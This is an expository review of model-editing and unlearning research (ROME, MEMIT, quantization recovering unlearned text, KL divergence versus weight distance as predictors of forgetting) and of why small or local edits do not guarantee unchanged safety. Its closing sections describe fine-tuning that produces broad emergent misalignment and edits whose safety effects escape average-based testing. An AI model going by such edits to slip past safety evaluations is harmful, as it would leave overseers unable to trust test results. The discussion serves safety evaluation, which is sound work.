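Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour on many others. Knowledge editing, which rewrites chosen weights directly, is meant to change one fact and leave the rest unchanged.

### How a rank-one edit works

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The researchers first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the model's internal values one position at a time. Restoring only the values in layer 15 at the last token of the name regained 8.7 of those points. Much of this effect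 came from the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, which process each token separately using two matrices.

ROME treats the second of these matrices, $W$, as a store of keys and values. The list of numbers that enters $W$ is the key $k$, which identifies the subject. The output, $v = Wk$, is the value, which carries what the model knows about that subject. An edit has three steps:

1. Run the subject's name through the model after 50 short random texts and average the numbers that enter $W$ at the name's last token. This gives the key $k_*$.
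2. Search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the output of $W$. The search also penalizes changes in how the model completes "[subject] is a". No weights have changed yet.
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia. The change to the weights is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so its rank is one. Multiplying the edited weight matrix by $k_*$ cancels the fraction and gives exactly the new value. For any other key $k$, the output changes by the same amount as for $k_*$, multiplied by $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k$ and divided by $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$. Of all the weight changes that store the new pair exactly, this one disturbs the existing pairs least, measured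 by total squared error.

Suppose keys have only two numbers, and the first is usually ten times as large as the second, so $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. For an edit with the key (1, 1), a common key such as (1, 0) receives 1% of the change, while the rarer key (0, 1) receives 99%. Without $C$, each would receive half. The method therefore protects common keys by shifting more of the change to unusual ones.

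MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), stores many facts at once and spreads them over several layers. In GPT-J, which has six billion weights, these are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT calculates the total change needed in the internal values at layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of it, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest. If every layer delivers its share exactly, all six contribute equally. Within each layer, the update is

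$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ contains the new keys, $R$ the changes their values need, and $C_0$ the weight given to old associations. Unlike ROME, MEMIT accepts small errors in the new facts in order to protect the old ones.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had made the new answer more probable than the true one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% for ROME, which was applied one fact at a time. MEMIT also lowered the model's score on questions about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, from 83.5% to 73.7%.

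### Effects beyond the edited fact

If a footballer changes teams, the league he plays in may also change, but who his mother is will not. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edited models get such related facts right. The tests counted only edits that had worked and questions whose underlying facts the model had known beforehand. Average accuracy for the editing methods ranged from 38% to 66%. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on facts that follow logically from the edit was 54% for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, which have more connected facts to update.

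After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL also correctly answered only 38% of questions about other facts on the same subject that should have stayed the same. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models. The models had kept their old answer in only 20% to 27% of these cases. In the rest, they avoided answering or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer.

Putting the new fact in the prompt ("Imagine that…") worked better than editing the weights. For a seven-billion-weight Llama model, it beat ROME by 29 points on average. So the model could often work out the consequences of a fact it had just read, but failed to when the same fact was written into its weights.

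One possible reason, explored in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), is that an edit carries over to a related fact only if the two facts have similar gradients. The problem also affects attempts to remove knowledge. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues give the example of damaging a model's knowledge of allergies by removing its knowledge of virology.

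### When one edit breaks the model

A few ROME edits are each enough to make the whole model collapse. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, applied each CounterFact edit separately to the original model. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity on ordinary sentences rose above 1,000. In the worst case for GPT-J, perplexity rose from 50 to about 184,000, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to zero.

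The usual test for side effects checks whether a model's answers to a few unrelated questions have changed, and it could miss severe damage to the model. One edit to GPT-2 XL, about which company makes a product called Motion, passed this test perfectly but raised perplexity to 6,275. Another edit, about the location of Vanderbilt University, failed the test completely but left perplexity normal.

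The cause was a mistake in ROME's code. Two papers identified it independently: *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The formula should use the averaged key throughout, but in some places the code used the key for the subject's name with no text before it. The formula divides by a kind of squared length, which is always positive when the keys match, but mixing two different keys can bring the denominator close to zero and make the update enormous. The table combines the two studies by Yang and colleagues.

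| Model | Edits that caused collapse | Average denominator in those edits | In other edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 0.04 | 9.60 |
| GPT-J | 85 | 0.04 | 12.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 0.01 | 2.63 |

In the two GPT models, the subjects were nearly always single words at the start of the prompt. The first token can't draw on any other token, and its internal values are very different from those of later tokens, so the two keys barely match. Llama 2 avoids this problem because it places a special marker before the text. Its 21 cases remain unexplained, though all have subjects that end in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr."

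These edits can be identified by the length of the update. For GPT-J, dividing the update's average numerator by its average denominator gives a length of roughly 3,500 for edits that caused collapse and 7 for others. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024), the edits that disabled a model moved the edited layer about 400 times as far as normal edits. A developer who compared each update's length with those of earlier updates could have rejected the dangerous edits before using the model.

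The "butterfly effect" therefore involved a very large change to the weights, even though the edit was low-rank and targeted only one fact. Removing a super weight, by contrast, is a tiny weight change with a huge effect. The size of the change is a good warning sign here because the edits being compared used the same method on the same layer. It is much less useful for judging the normal edits, which all changed the weights only slightly but often damaged other facts about their subject.

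Using the averaged key everywhere prevents the collapse. In GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity after any one of the problem edits fell from about 26,000 to 71, close to the original model's 69. But only 5% of those edits worked, because users' prompts still began with the unusual first token. Adding random text before each prompt raised the success rate to 100%, though only 17% of the edits carried over to reworded prompts.

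### Slow damage over many edits

A model that needs regular updates will receive many edits in a row. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli made sequences of 1,000 ROME edits to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. At first, almost every edit succeeded, but the models slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits, they suddenly lost nearly all their abilities.

The edit that triggered the sudden loss also disabled a fresh model, so the earlier edits did not cause it. Yang and colleagues counted 85 collapses among 21,919 facts, so a random sequence of edits to GPT-J should include such a fact about once every 258 edits, which is consistent with when the loss occurred.

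With MEMIT, GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400 edits, but the fact that triggered the collapse did no such damage when the researchers edited it first. The earlier edits must have made the model less able to tolerate further ones. The distance between the edited layers and their original weights grew gradually, then jumped at the point of collapse. The gradual growth gave no sign of how many more edits the model could take.

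Correcting ROME's code removes the sudden collapses but not the slow damage. After 5,000 edits in a row with the corrected version, GPT-J preferred the new answer for 98% of the edited facts, compared with 62% for the original code. But its score on facts about similar subjects, which the edits should not have changed, was 60%, compared with 81% when the researchers made each edit separately.

Part of the slow damage may come from growth in the edited matrices. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits to a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights increased the length (norm) of the edited matrices to more than ten times its original value. AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts updates to directions that should not affect stored knowledge, doubled the length. Every edit increased it. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized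 Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found the same steady growth in GPT-2 XL with all four methods it tested, and scores on other tasks fell as well.

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) analyses this growth for the simplest form of the update, in which $C$ is the identity matrix. If $v_{\text{old}}$ is what the matrix returns for the key before an edit and $v_{\text{new}}$ is what it returns afterwards, expanding the square gives

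$$\lVert W_n\rVert^2 = \lVert W_{n-1}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert v_{\text{new}}\rVert^2 - \lVert v_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}{\lVert k\rVert^2}$$

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. If new values also get longer as the matrix grows, each edit adds more than the last, and the growth becomes exponential, as the paper observed. At a constant rate, a tenfold increase over 10,000 edits is only 0.02% per edit. A developer checking each edit's size would see nothing unusual, so they would also need to track the matrix's total growth.

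Length may not directly cause the damage. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) points to the condition number, the ratio of the most to the least that a matrix stretches its inputs, and introduces a method that limits how much edits can disturb the matrix. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) introduces REVIVE, which protects the directions in which the original matrix acts most strongly, and tests it on Llama 3 with up to 20,000 edits. REVIVE also slowed the growth in length, so its success doesn't show whether length or direction matters more.

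### Do the edits work in normal use?

Many reported success rates come from a test called teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer before it predicts the next one. This can give a model credit for an answer it would not produce for a user. For example, if the new answer is "Rio de Janeiro" but the edited model would tell a user "Paris", the test still gives it "Rio", and it may then correctly predict "de" and "Janeiro" and get two of the three words right.

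*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the two ways of testing and found that every editing method did worse when the model had to write the answer itself, with the weakest methods declining the most. According to *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), this is one reason aggressively updated models can do well in the easier test and badly in real use.

An edit can also fail when the prompt takes a different form. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli used ROME to teach models facts as questions and answers, then tested the same facts by giving the models sentences to complete. The models failed about 70% of the time. One had learned to answer that the musician Herb Pomeroy attended Harvard, but completed a sentence about his college with "Oxford University".

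*EtCon* (2025), which adds a consolidation stage after each edit, uses a more demanding test. The model has to reason step by step and write a complete answer, which a stronger model then marks. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) argues that even a correct answer under this kind of marking doesn't show that the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model.

### Removed knowledge that returns after rounding

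The same doubt applies to *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, such as private or copyrighted text. One common method reverses ordinary training, making the unwanted text less likely. To protect the model's other abilities, developers usually take very small training steps and penalise changes in its behaviour on text it should still know.

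In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed news articles and the Harry Potter novels from models in this way, then rounded the weights. The table shows how closely a model's continuations matched the text of the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Unrounded | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
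| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

Rounding to four bits brought back most of the memorized text. The model that had never seen the novels had no such text to recover. Rounding also undid the damage that unlearning had done to related knowledge the model was supposed to keep. The unlearned model's score on that material rose from 33.7 to 51.3, almost the same as the rounded original's 50.5. Across the unlearning methods that protected other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83% after. Two more advanced ways of rounding to four bits gave similar results.

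Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the rounding step. If the largest weight in a block is 200, four-bit rounding has steps of 25 and eight-bit rounding has steps of about 1.6. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5, four-bit rounding turns both values into 0, but eight-bit rounding keeps them different. When most weights move by much less than a step, the rounded versions of the original and edited models are nearly identical. *QUAIL* (2026) found that, after standard unlearning, more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same four-bit value as before.

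This may not be the whole explanation. A weight near the boundary between two rounded values can cross it after a tiny move and jump a full step. If every weight moved by a thousandth of a step, about one in a thousand would cross, and the average change would be the same as before rounding. Rounding therefore replaces many small, coordinated changes with a few large ones, and the removal may also fail because those large changes disrupt it. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) supports this idea with a method that searches for weights around which small changes do not bring the knowledge back. The removal then largely survives four-bit rounding.

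On either account, the smaller edit had the larger effect on the tested behaviour. With an overlap of 99.9%, unlearning would have moved weights by about a thousandth of a step on average, whereas four-bit rounding moves them by about a quarter of a step. Yet unlearning cut the original model's memorization score by 87 points, while rounding cut it by only 15. The effect of unlearning did not survive a routine later edit, however.

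Edits that remove knowledge lastingly have usually been bigger or less gentle. Zhang and colleagues took larger training steps, but only in the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. In one case this reduced the memorization score after four-bit rounding from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score on related material fell from 51.3 to 35.5. In another, the model's score on a test of truthfulness dropped from 35.1 to 0.2 even before rounding.

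Later methods do better, though the problem persists in older ones. *DurableUn* (2026) tested seven methods and found that knowledge returned at four bits but not at eight. The method that had removed knowledge most thoroughly showed the largest relative recovery, 19-fold, but accuracy rose only from 0.8% to about 15%. QUAIL trains the model to keep a margin between its old and new token scores, so that the difference survives rounding. *KUDA* (2026) changes the model's internal values more strongly, and the knowledge stayed removed at both precisions, with some loss of other abilities at four bits.

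*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compared its unlearned models, after rounding, with models retrained without the unwanted text. On news articles, four-bit rounding raised the unlearned model's memorization score from 1.1 to 5.8, well below the retrained model's 20.1. The paper also notes that other simple attacks can often recover unlearned knowledge, so a low score after rounding does not prove that the knowledge was removed.

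## Which measurements predict how far behaviour has moved

Unlearning can change a tested behaviour much more than four-bit rounding does, even though it changes the weights much less. Deciding whether to retest an edited model therefore requires a better measure than the size of the edit. Most research on such measures concerns *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task.

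### A direct comparison

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared eleven possible predictors of forgetting to find out why supervised fine-tuning makes a model forget more of its old abilities than reinforcement learning does, even when both reach the same score on the new task. They trained dozens of copies of a three-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, varying settings such as the size of the training steps. Reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, with no penalty for moving away from the base model. It left scores almost unchanged on six unrelated tests of skills such as programming and following instructions, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most steeply after training on maths.

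Training language models hundreds of times would have cost too much, so the comparison of predictors uses a toy task. A small network first learned from 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. Fine-tuning then used only the digits, and the network had to name any digit with the same parity (even or odd) as the one pictured. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. Forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy in recognising clothing.

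The researchers trained the network in five ways, with about 500 results for each. For every predictor, they fitted a curve and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, base model first (forward) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, edited model first (reverse) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
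| Straight-line distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 length | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations (two versions) | 0.52 and 0.55 |

There is no figure for the other two candidates, the number of changed weights and the rank of the change. The output distances are all calculated on the new task, so they require no data from the old one.

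Weight distance partly predicts how far behaviour has moved, so it can help a developer choose which edited models to test first. It is not fully reliable, because some networks forgot a lot after a small weight change and others kept what they had learned after a large one.

The Fisher-weighted length of the edit was a surprisingly weak predictor of forgetting. For a very small edit, this length estimates the KL divergence on the inputs used to calculate it. Shenfeld and colleagues used inputs from the old task, so the length should have tracked forgetting closely. The most likely explanation is that the edits were too large for the estimate to be accurate.

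The researchers also tested whether reducing KL divergence reduces forgetting. The original network had learned to spread its answers over all the correct digits. One supervised version trained it to always answer 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones, which is correct but far from its original behaviour. Another used correct labels chosen to minimise KL divergence, and it forgot even less than reinforcement learning, so the type of training can't be the whole explanation. But labels close to the network's original answers may also require smaller weight changes, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of KL divergence from that of the size of the weight changes.

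In the language models, KL divergence had an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates. The table gives weight distance figures only for the toy network, so it doesn't show how large the gap between the two predictors is in language models.

Forgetting is also only one kind of behavioural change. A model could score as well as before on every test and still start flattering its users. For bad medical advice, KL divergence ranked the narrow and general solutions correctly, but length usually did not.

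### Later tests of the KL result

Other studies also find that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but with a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on three tasks and measured how many points the models lost on other tasks. Across all models, tasks and training methods, the correlation between KL divergence and points lost was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation in points lost.

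Much of that correlation comes from the contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. In the paper's results for two small models on three tasks, reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in all six cases. The two supervised methods trained the model on either its own correct answers or a larger model's, and the one with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of the six cases.

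How much a model loses at a given KL divergence can also depend on the task, so a developer can't apply a safe limit from one task to another. A Qwen model trained on its own answers to general-knowledge questions lost 14 points with a divergence of 3.0, while a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning on the number puzzle Countdown lost nothing with a divergence of 70.6.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a partial failure to replicate the link between KL divergence and forgetting. The researchers used several methods to teach two models new material from documents, then compared KL divergence on the training text with forgetting in maths and in following instructions. For invented news stories, all four correlations were positive, between 0.22 and 0.54. For biomedical documents, three of the four were negative,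 the lowest being −0.55. Each correlation rests on only six results, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant. The study is too small to refute the link, but it doesn't support it either.

One reason for the mixed results may be that these studies measured KL divergence on the new task, while forgetting happens on old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that limiting divergence on the new task prevents forgetting only if the new data are similar enough to the old. It proves a bound that uses the old task instead:

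$$|\text{change in average score}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of the score, $H$ is the length of an answer in tokens, and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}$ is the average divergence per token on the old task. For answers of 200 tokens and a score from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token limits the change to 10 percentage points. At 0.01 nats, the limit is 100 points, which is the most the score could change anyway.

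A language model has too many old tasks to measure them all, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a predictor that needs only the new task.

### Why a count of changed weights can mislead

Reinforcement learning often seems to change few of a model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models and found that between 68.5% and 96% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The paper suggests that this may be why reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's abilities.

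*RL's Razor* found a simpler cause for the unchanged weights in the way computers store them. Most training software uses a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so a weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its stored value changes. Repeating the training in a more precise 32-bit format produced models that performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse.

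*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, so training computed an update for nearly all of them. But a typical step moves a weight by only about 0.000003, and a weight stored in bfloat16 can't register a change much smaller than 1/256 of its size. About 99% of the stored weights therefore stayed the same from one step to the next. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small changes add up, so a stored weight may change after many steps in the same direction.

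The number format can greatly affect how many weights are counted as changed. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many weights changed in a typical update to a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model during reinforcement learning.

| Number format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 2.4% |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 0.61% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

The two 16-bit formats differ because FP16 stores more significant digits. By this measure, the same update is about 1,500 times as large in 32 bits as in 8 bits.

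Mukherjee and colleagues have evidence that the sparsity reflects something real about the training. They retrained two models from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models performed as well as the originals or better, and more than 90% of their weights matched those of the originals. But rounding could also explain this result, because freezing weights whose changes were too small to register should make little difference.

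Mukherjee and colleagues' second argument is stronger. Supervised training on correct answers that the model had written itself also left 91% of weights unchanged. A method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers left only about 7% unchanged when the text was unfamiliar to the model. They conclude that sparse updates come mainly from training on text like the model's own.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two explanations. It first corrects how Mukherjee and colleagues counted unchanged weights. They had ignored any change below 0.00001, which can be up to 10% of a weight of 0.0001. With a test suited to bfloat16, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning, so the two kinds of training do differ.

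Zhu and colleagues also compared five models that other developers had trained from the same starting point with different data and methods. Training tended to change the same weights in each model. In one layer, about 58% of the weights changed in either of two models were changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning consistently makes larger changes in some places than in others, and that rounding hides the smaller ones. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity.

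A count of changed weights may therefore help identify how a model was trained, but it is a poor measure of how much its behaviour changed. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a model by choosing which weights to set to zero, and deletes fewer than one in 2,000. KL divergence on the new task stayed at or below 0.05, and accuracy on earlier tasks stayed within a point of the original. Full fine-tuning reached divergences of 1.0 to 1.5 and lost 1.3 to 3.1 points. But the researchers also tested another method that trains a similar share of weights, and concluded that the small number of edited weights did not explain the low forgetting. Deleting the wrong weight can be disastrous, as removing a single super weight from Llama-7B showed.

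### Equal scores, different answers

Measuring outputs directly avoids these problems, but a test score can stay the same even when many answers change. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and after an edit, 100 of its right answers become wrong and 100 of its wrong answers become right. Both versions score 80%, yet they disagree on at least 200 questions, and on more if some wrong answers changed to different wrong answers. When both scores are 80%, anywhere from zero to 400 answers could have switched between right and wrong.

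Compressed models often keep their accuracy while changing many of their answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* compared six ways of rounding a model's weights on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within two points of the original, but most of the methods flipped many answers, up to 13.6%. Accuracy holds steady when about as many answers become right as become wrong. If a wrong answer to a four-option question changes at random, it has only a one in three chance of becoming right, so wrong answers must change more often than right ones or tend to change to the right option. Both are plausible if the model was nearly undecided between the right option and a wrong one.

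Some answers change for reasons unrelated to the edit. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes earlier work in which answers changed after researchers restarted a model, ran it with different software or grouped its questions differently. The researchers counted only the changes beyond this background level. A developer who finds that 2% of answers have changed after an edit should therefore first run the unedited model twice and compare the two sets of answers.

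*Sirius-Tiamat* also cites a study of 19 language models in which the share of flipped answers was close to the average total variation distance. A developer could use that relation to estimate one from the other. But the two were far apart in Qamar and colleagues' test, which measured the distance over the whole vocabulary, so the relation must depend on which outputs the distance covers.

Flips work only for questions with a right answer. For open-ended text, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave 32 models the same 10,000 prompts and used another model to turn each response into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar texts have similar lists. The distance between models $m$ and $m'$ is the average over all $N$ prompts:

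$$D_{m,m'} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert E_m[i] - E_{m'}[i]\rVert$$

where $E_m[i]$ is the list for model $m$'s response to prompt $i$. This needs only the text that a model writes, so it works for models whose weights are secret. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family, such as Claude or Llama. Three other models for converting the text gave similar results.

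The method's value for small edits is less clear, because Qiao and colleagues compared separately released models rather than slightly edited copies. If a model chooses its words with some randomness, two of its responses to the same prompt would differ, so even its distance from itself would be above zero. As with flips, a small distance is meaningful only relative to that background level.

### What an average leaves out

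An average can also be tiny when a model's behaviour has changed completely in rare cases. Suppose a base model always refuses a certain dangerous request, and an edited version refuses it only once in 22,000 tries. The KL divergence on that prompt is the logarithm of 22,000, or about 10 nats. If such prompts make up one in a million and the models agree on all the others, the average divergence is

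$$\frac{10}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.00001 \text{ nats}$$

The models trained by deleting weights, which forgot very little, had divergences up to 5,000 times as large.

Testing on random prompts is unlikely to reveal the change. A sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including one of the dangerous prompts, and a 95% chance would require about three million. But someone who knows which request works can send it every time, so a prompt that is rare in testing may be common in that person's use of the model.

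Averaging over tokens can hide a change in the same way. Whether a model refuses may depend mostly on the first token of its answer. If the divergence is 10 nats at that token and close to zero for the next 499, the average over the answer is about 0.02 nats.

Reporting the largest divergences alongside the average solves part of this problem. It would show the change at the first word. It would also show the change on the dangerous request, but only if the test included that request, since divergence can't be measured on prompts that nobody tried.

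### Where weight distance works

Weight distance is most useful for comparing similar edits to the same base model. If the outputs are about equally sensitive to two edits, the edit that moves the weights further should change them more. This is why weight distance can predict the effect of random noise and identify the ROME edits that made a model collapse. It is less reliable when edits move the weights in different directions, which may happen when the training methods or data differ.

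Distance is also a useful measurement for successive versions of a model from one training run. *ORBIT* (2026) describes training a Gemma model with one billion weights to recommend products. The researchers saved a copy every 2,000 steps, measured its distance from the starting model, and tested how well it still handled ordinary text. They concluded that moving far from the starting model can cause severe forgetting, and that in this setting distance can substitute for testing and needs no data. Their method uses the distance to decide when to average the model's weights with earlier ones.

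Distance can sometimes also rank different training methods correctly. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compares Muon and Adam, two optimizers (rules that turn gradients into weight changes). In full fine-tuning of Llama 2 on maths or code, Muon turned the weights 5.6 to 7.4 times as far from their original direction as Adam did, measured by cosine distance. After the maths training, the model trained with Muon had also forgotten more than the one trained with Adam, even though it had learned the new task less well.

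In *RAFT* (2026), a three-billion-weight model kept more of its abilities when trained with a method designed to reduce forgetting than with standard fine-tuning. The method moved the weights by 4.6% of their length, compared with 5.2% for standard fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that distance isn't the only factor. A comparison of two methods can't show whether the smaller distance caused the improvement.

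Weight distance can also be useful as a penalty during training. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, adds a cost for moving weights that mattered to earlier tasks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta'_i - \theta_i)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_{ii}$ is the Fisher information for weight $i$ alone. The penalty approximates the KL divergence on the old task, ignoring interactions between weights. It only has to steer training towards a solution that forgets less, so it can be useful without predicting forgetting accurately across all possible edits.

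Limiting changes to the weights can work better than limiting changes to the outputs. In its experiments on learning from documents, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* compared ordinary fine-tuning with two restricted versions. One penalised KL divergence from the original model's outputs, and the other trained only a low-rank adapter. The table shows scores for a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights after training on the invented news stories.

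| Training | Following instructions | Maths | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 49.9 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.8 | 24.5 | 40.9 |
| With KL penalty | 69.8 | 27.6 | 40.1 |
| Low-rank adapter | 75.9 | 43.5 | 35.6 |

The adapter preserved far more of the model's skill in maths than the KL penalty did. It also preserved both old skills better than the penalty in a Llama model with eight billion weights, but this result did not hold in a smaller Qwen model. The penalty may have helped so little because it measured divergence on news stories, which are unlike maths problems. The adapter also learned fewer of the new facts, which may explain some of its advantage.

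## Safety arguments and rules that rest on the size of an edit

Weight distance can help a developer compare similar edits to one model. Companies and regulators also use the size of an edit to decide whether a changed model needs retesting, which is a harder decision. Four arguments draw a conclusion about safety from the premise that a change is small or local.

### "The old tests still apply"

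A developer who skips retesting might reason like this:

- The base model passed its safety tests.
- The edited model's weights are close to the base model's.
- Models with close weights behave alike.
- Therefore the edited model would pass the tests too.

The argument depends on closeness to the original model guaranteeing similar behaviour, and there are clear counterexamples. When Soligo and colleagues taught a model to give bad medical advice, the versions with broad emergent misalignment usually lay closer to the original than the versions that misbehaved only on medical questions. Chen and colleagues' edit from harmful examples was about 370 times smaller than the change that had turned Qwen2.5 into a chat model, yet safety collapsed quickly when the model was moved in the edit's direction.

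Pointing out that the new training data are harmless adds little to a safety argument based on the size of an edit. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which harmless fine-tuning, low-rank adapters or pruning (deleting weights) made models less safe. Bach and colleagues saw the same effect after training on ordinary instructions.

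The argument would hold if someone proved that every edit up to a certain length is safe. The best available bound, from Chen and colleagues' work on random noise, covers only edits far shorter than those produced by any fine-tuning run they measured. A developer could also rely on a small KL divergence on the test inputs rather than on closeness of weights. This does limit how far the scores can move, but it requires running the edited model on the tests, which is much of the work that the argument was supposed to save.

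Small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose a developer tests one version of a model and then makes 50 updates, each of which moves the weights by 1% of their original length in the same direction. Each version is close to the one before it, but the final version is 50% of that length away from the tested one. Anyone who relies on closeness should therefore measure it from the last tested version.

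### "The edit touches only one place"

This argument is about where the edit falls:

- A model's safety depends on particular weights, or on particular directions in weight space.
- The edit leaves those alone.
- Therefore the model is as safe as before.

An edit can leave every safety-related weight untouched and still change the inputs those weights receive, because each layer works on the output of earlier layers. The location of an edit therefore isn't enough to establish that safety behaviour is unaffected. ROME rewrites a single matrix but often damages the model's recall of other facts about the same subject, and a rank-one adapter can make a model broadly misaligned.

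Directions are a more promising candidate. If safety had its own directions, a developer could remove the part of any update that lies in them and keep the rest. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. Each model had a pretrained version and an aligned version, which its developers had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The researchers subtracted the pretrained weights from the aligned weights and found the directions in which the two differed most. They did the same with versions they had trained themselves on only safe answers.

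They then fine-tuned the models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate directions. The models retained more of both their new maths skill and their new harmfulness than they did with random directions. This suggests that the candidate directions don't govern safety alone, since they would then have mattered much more for the harmful update.

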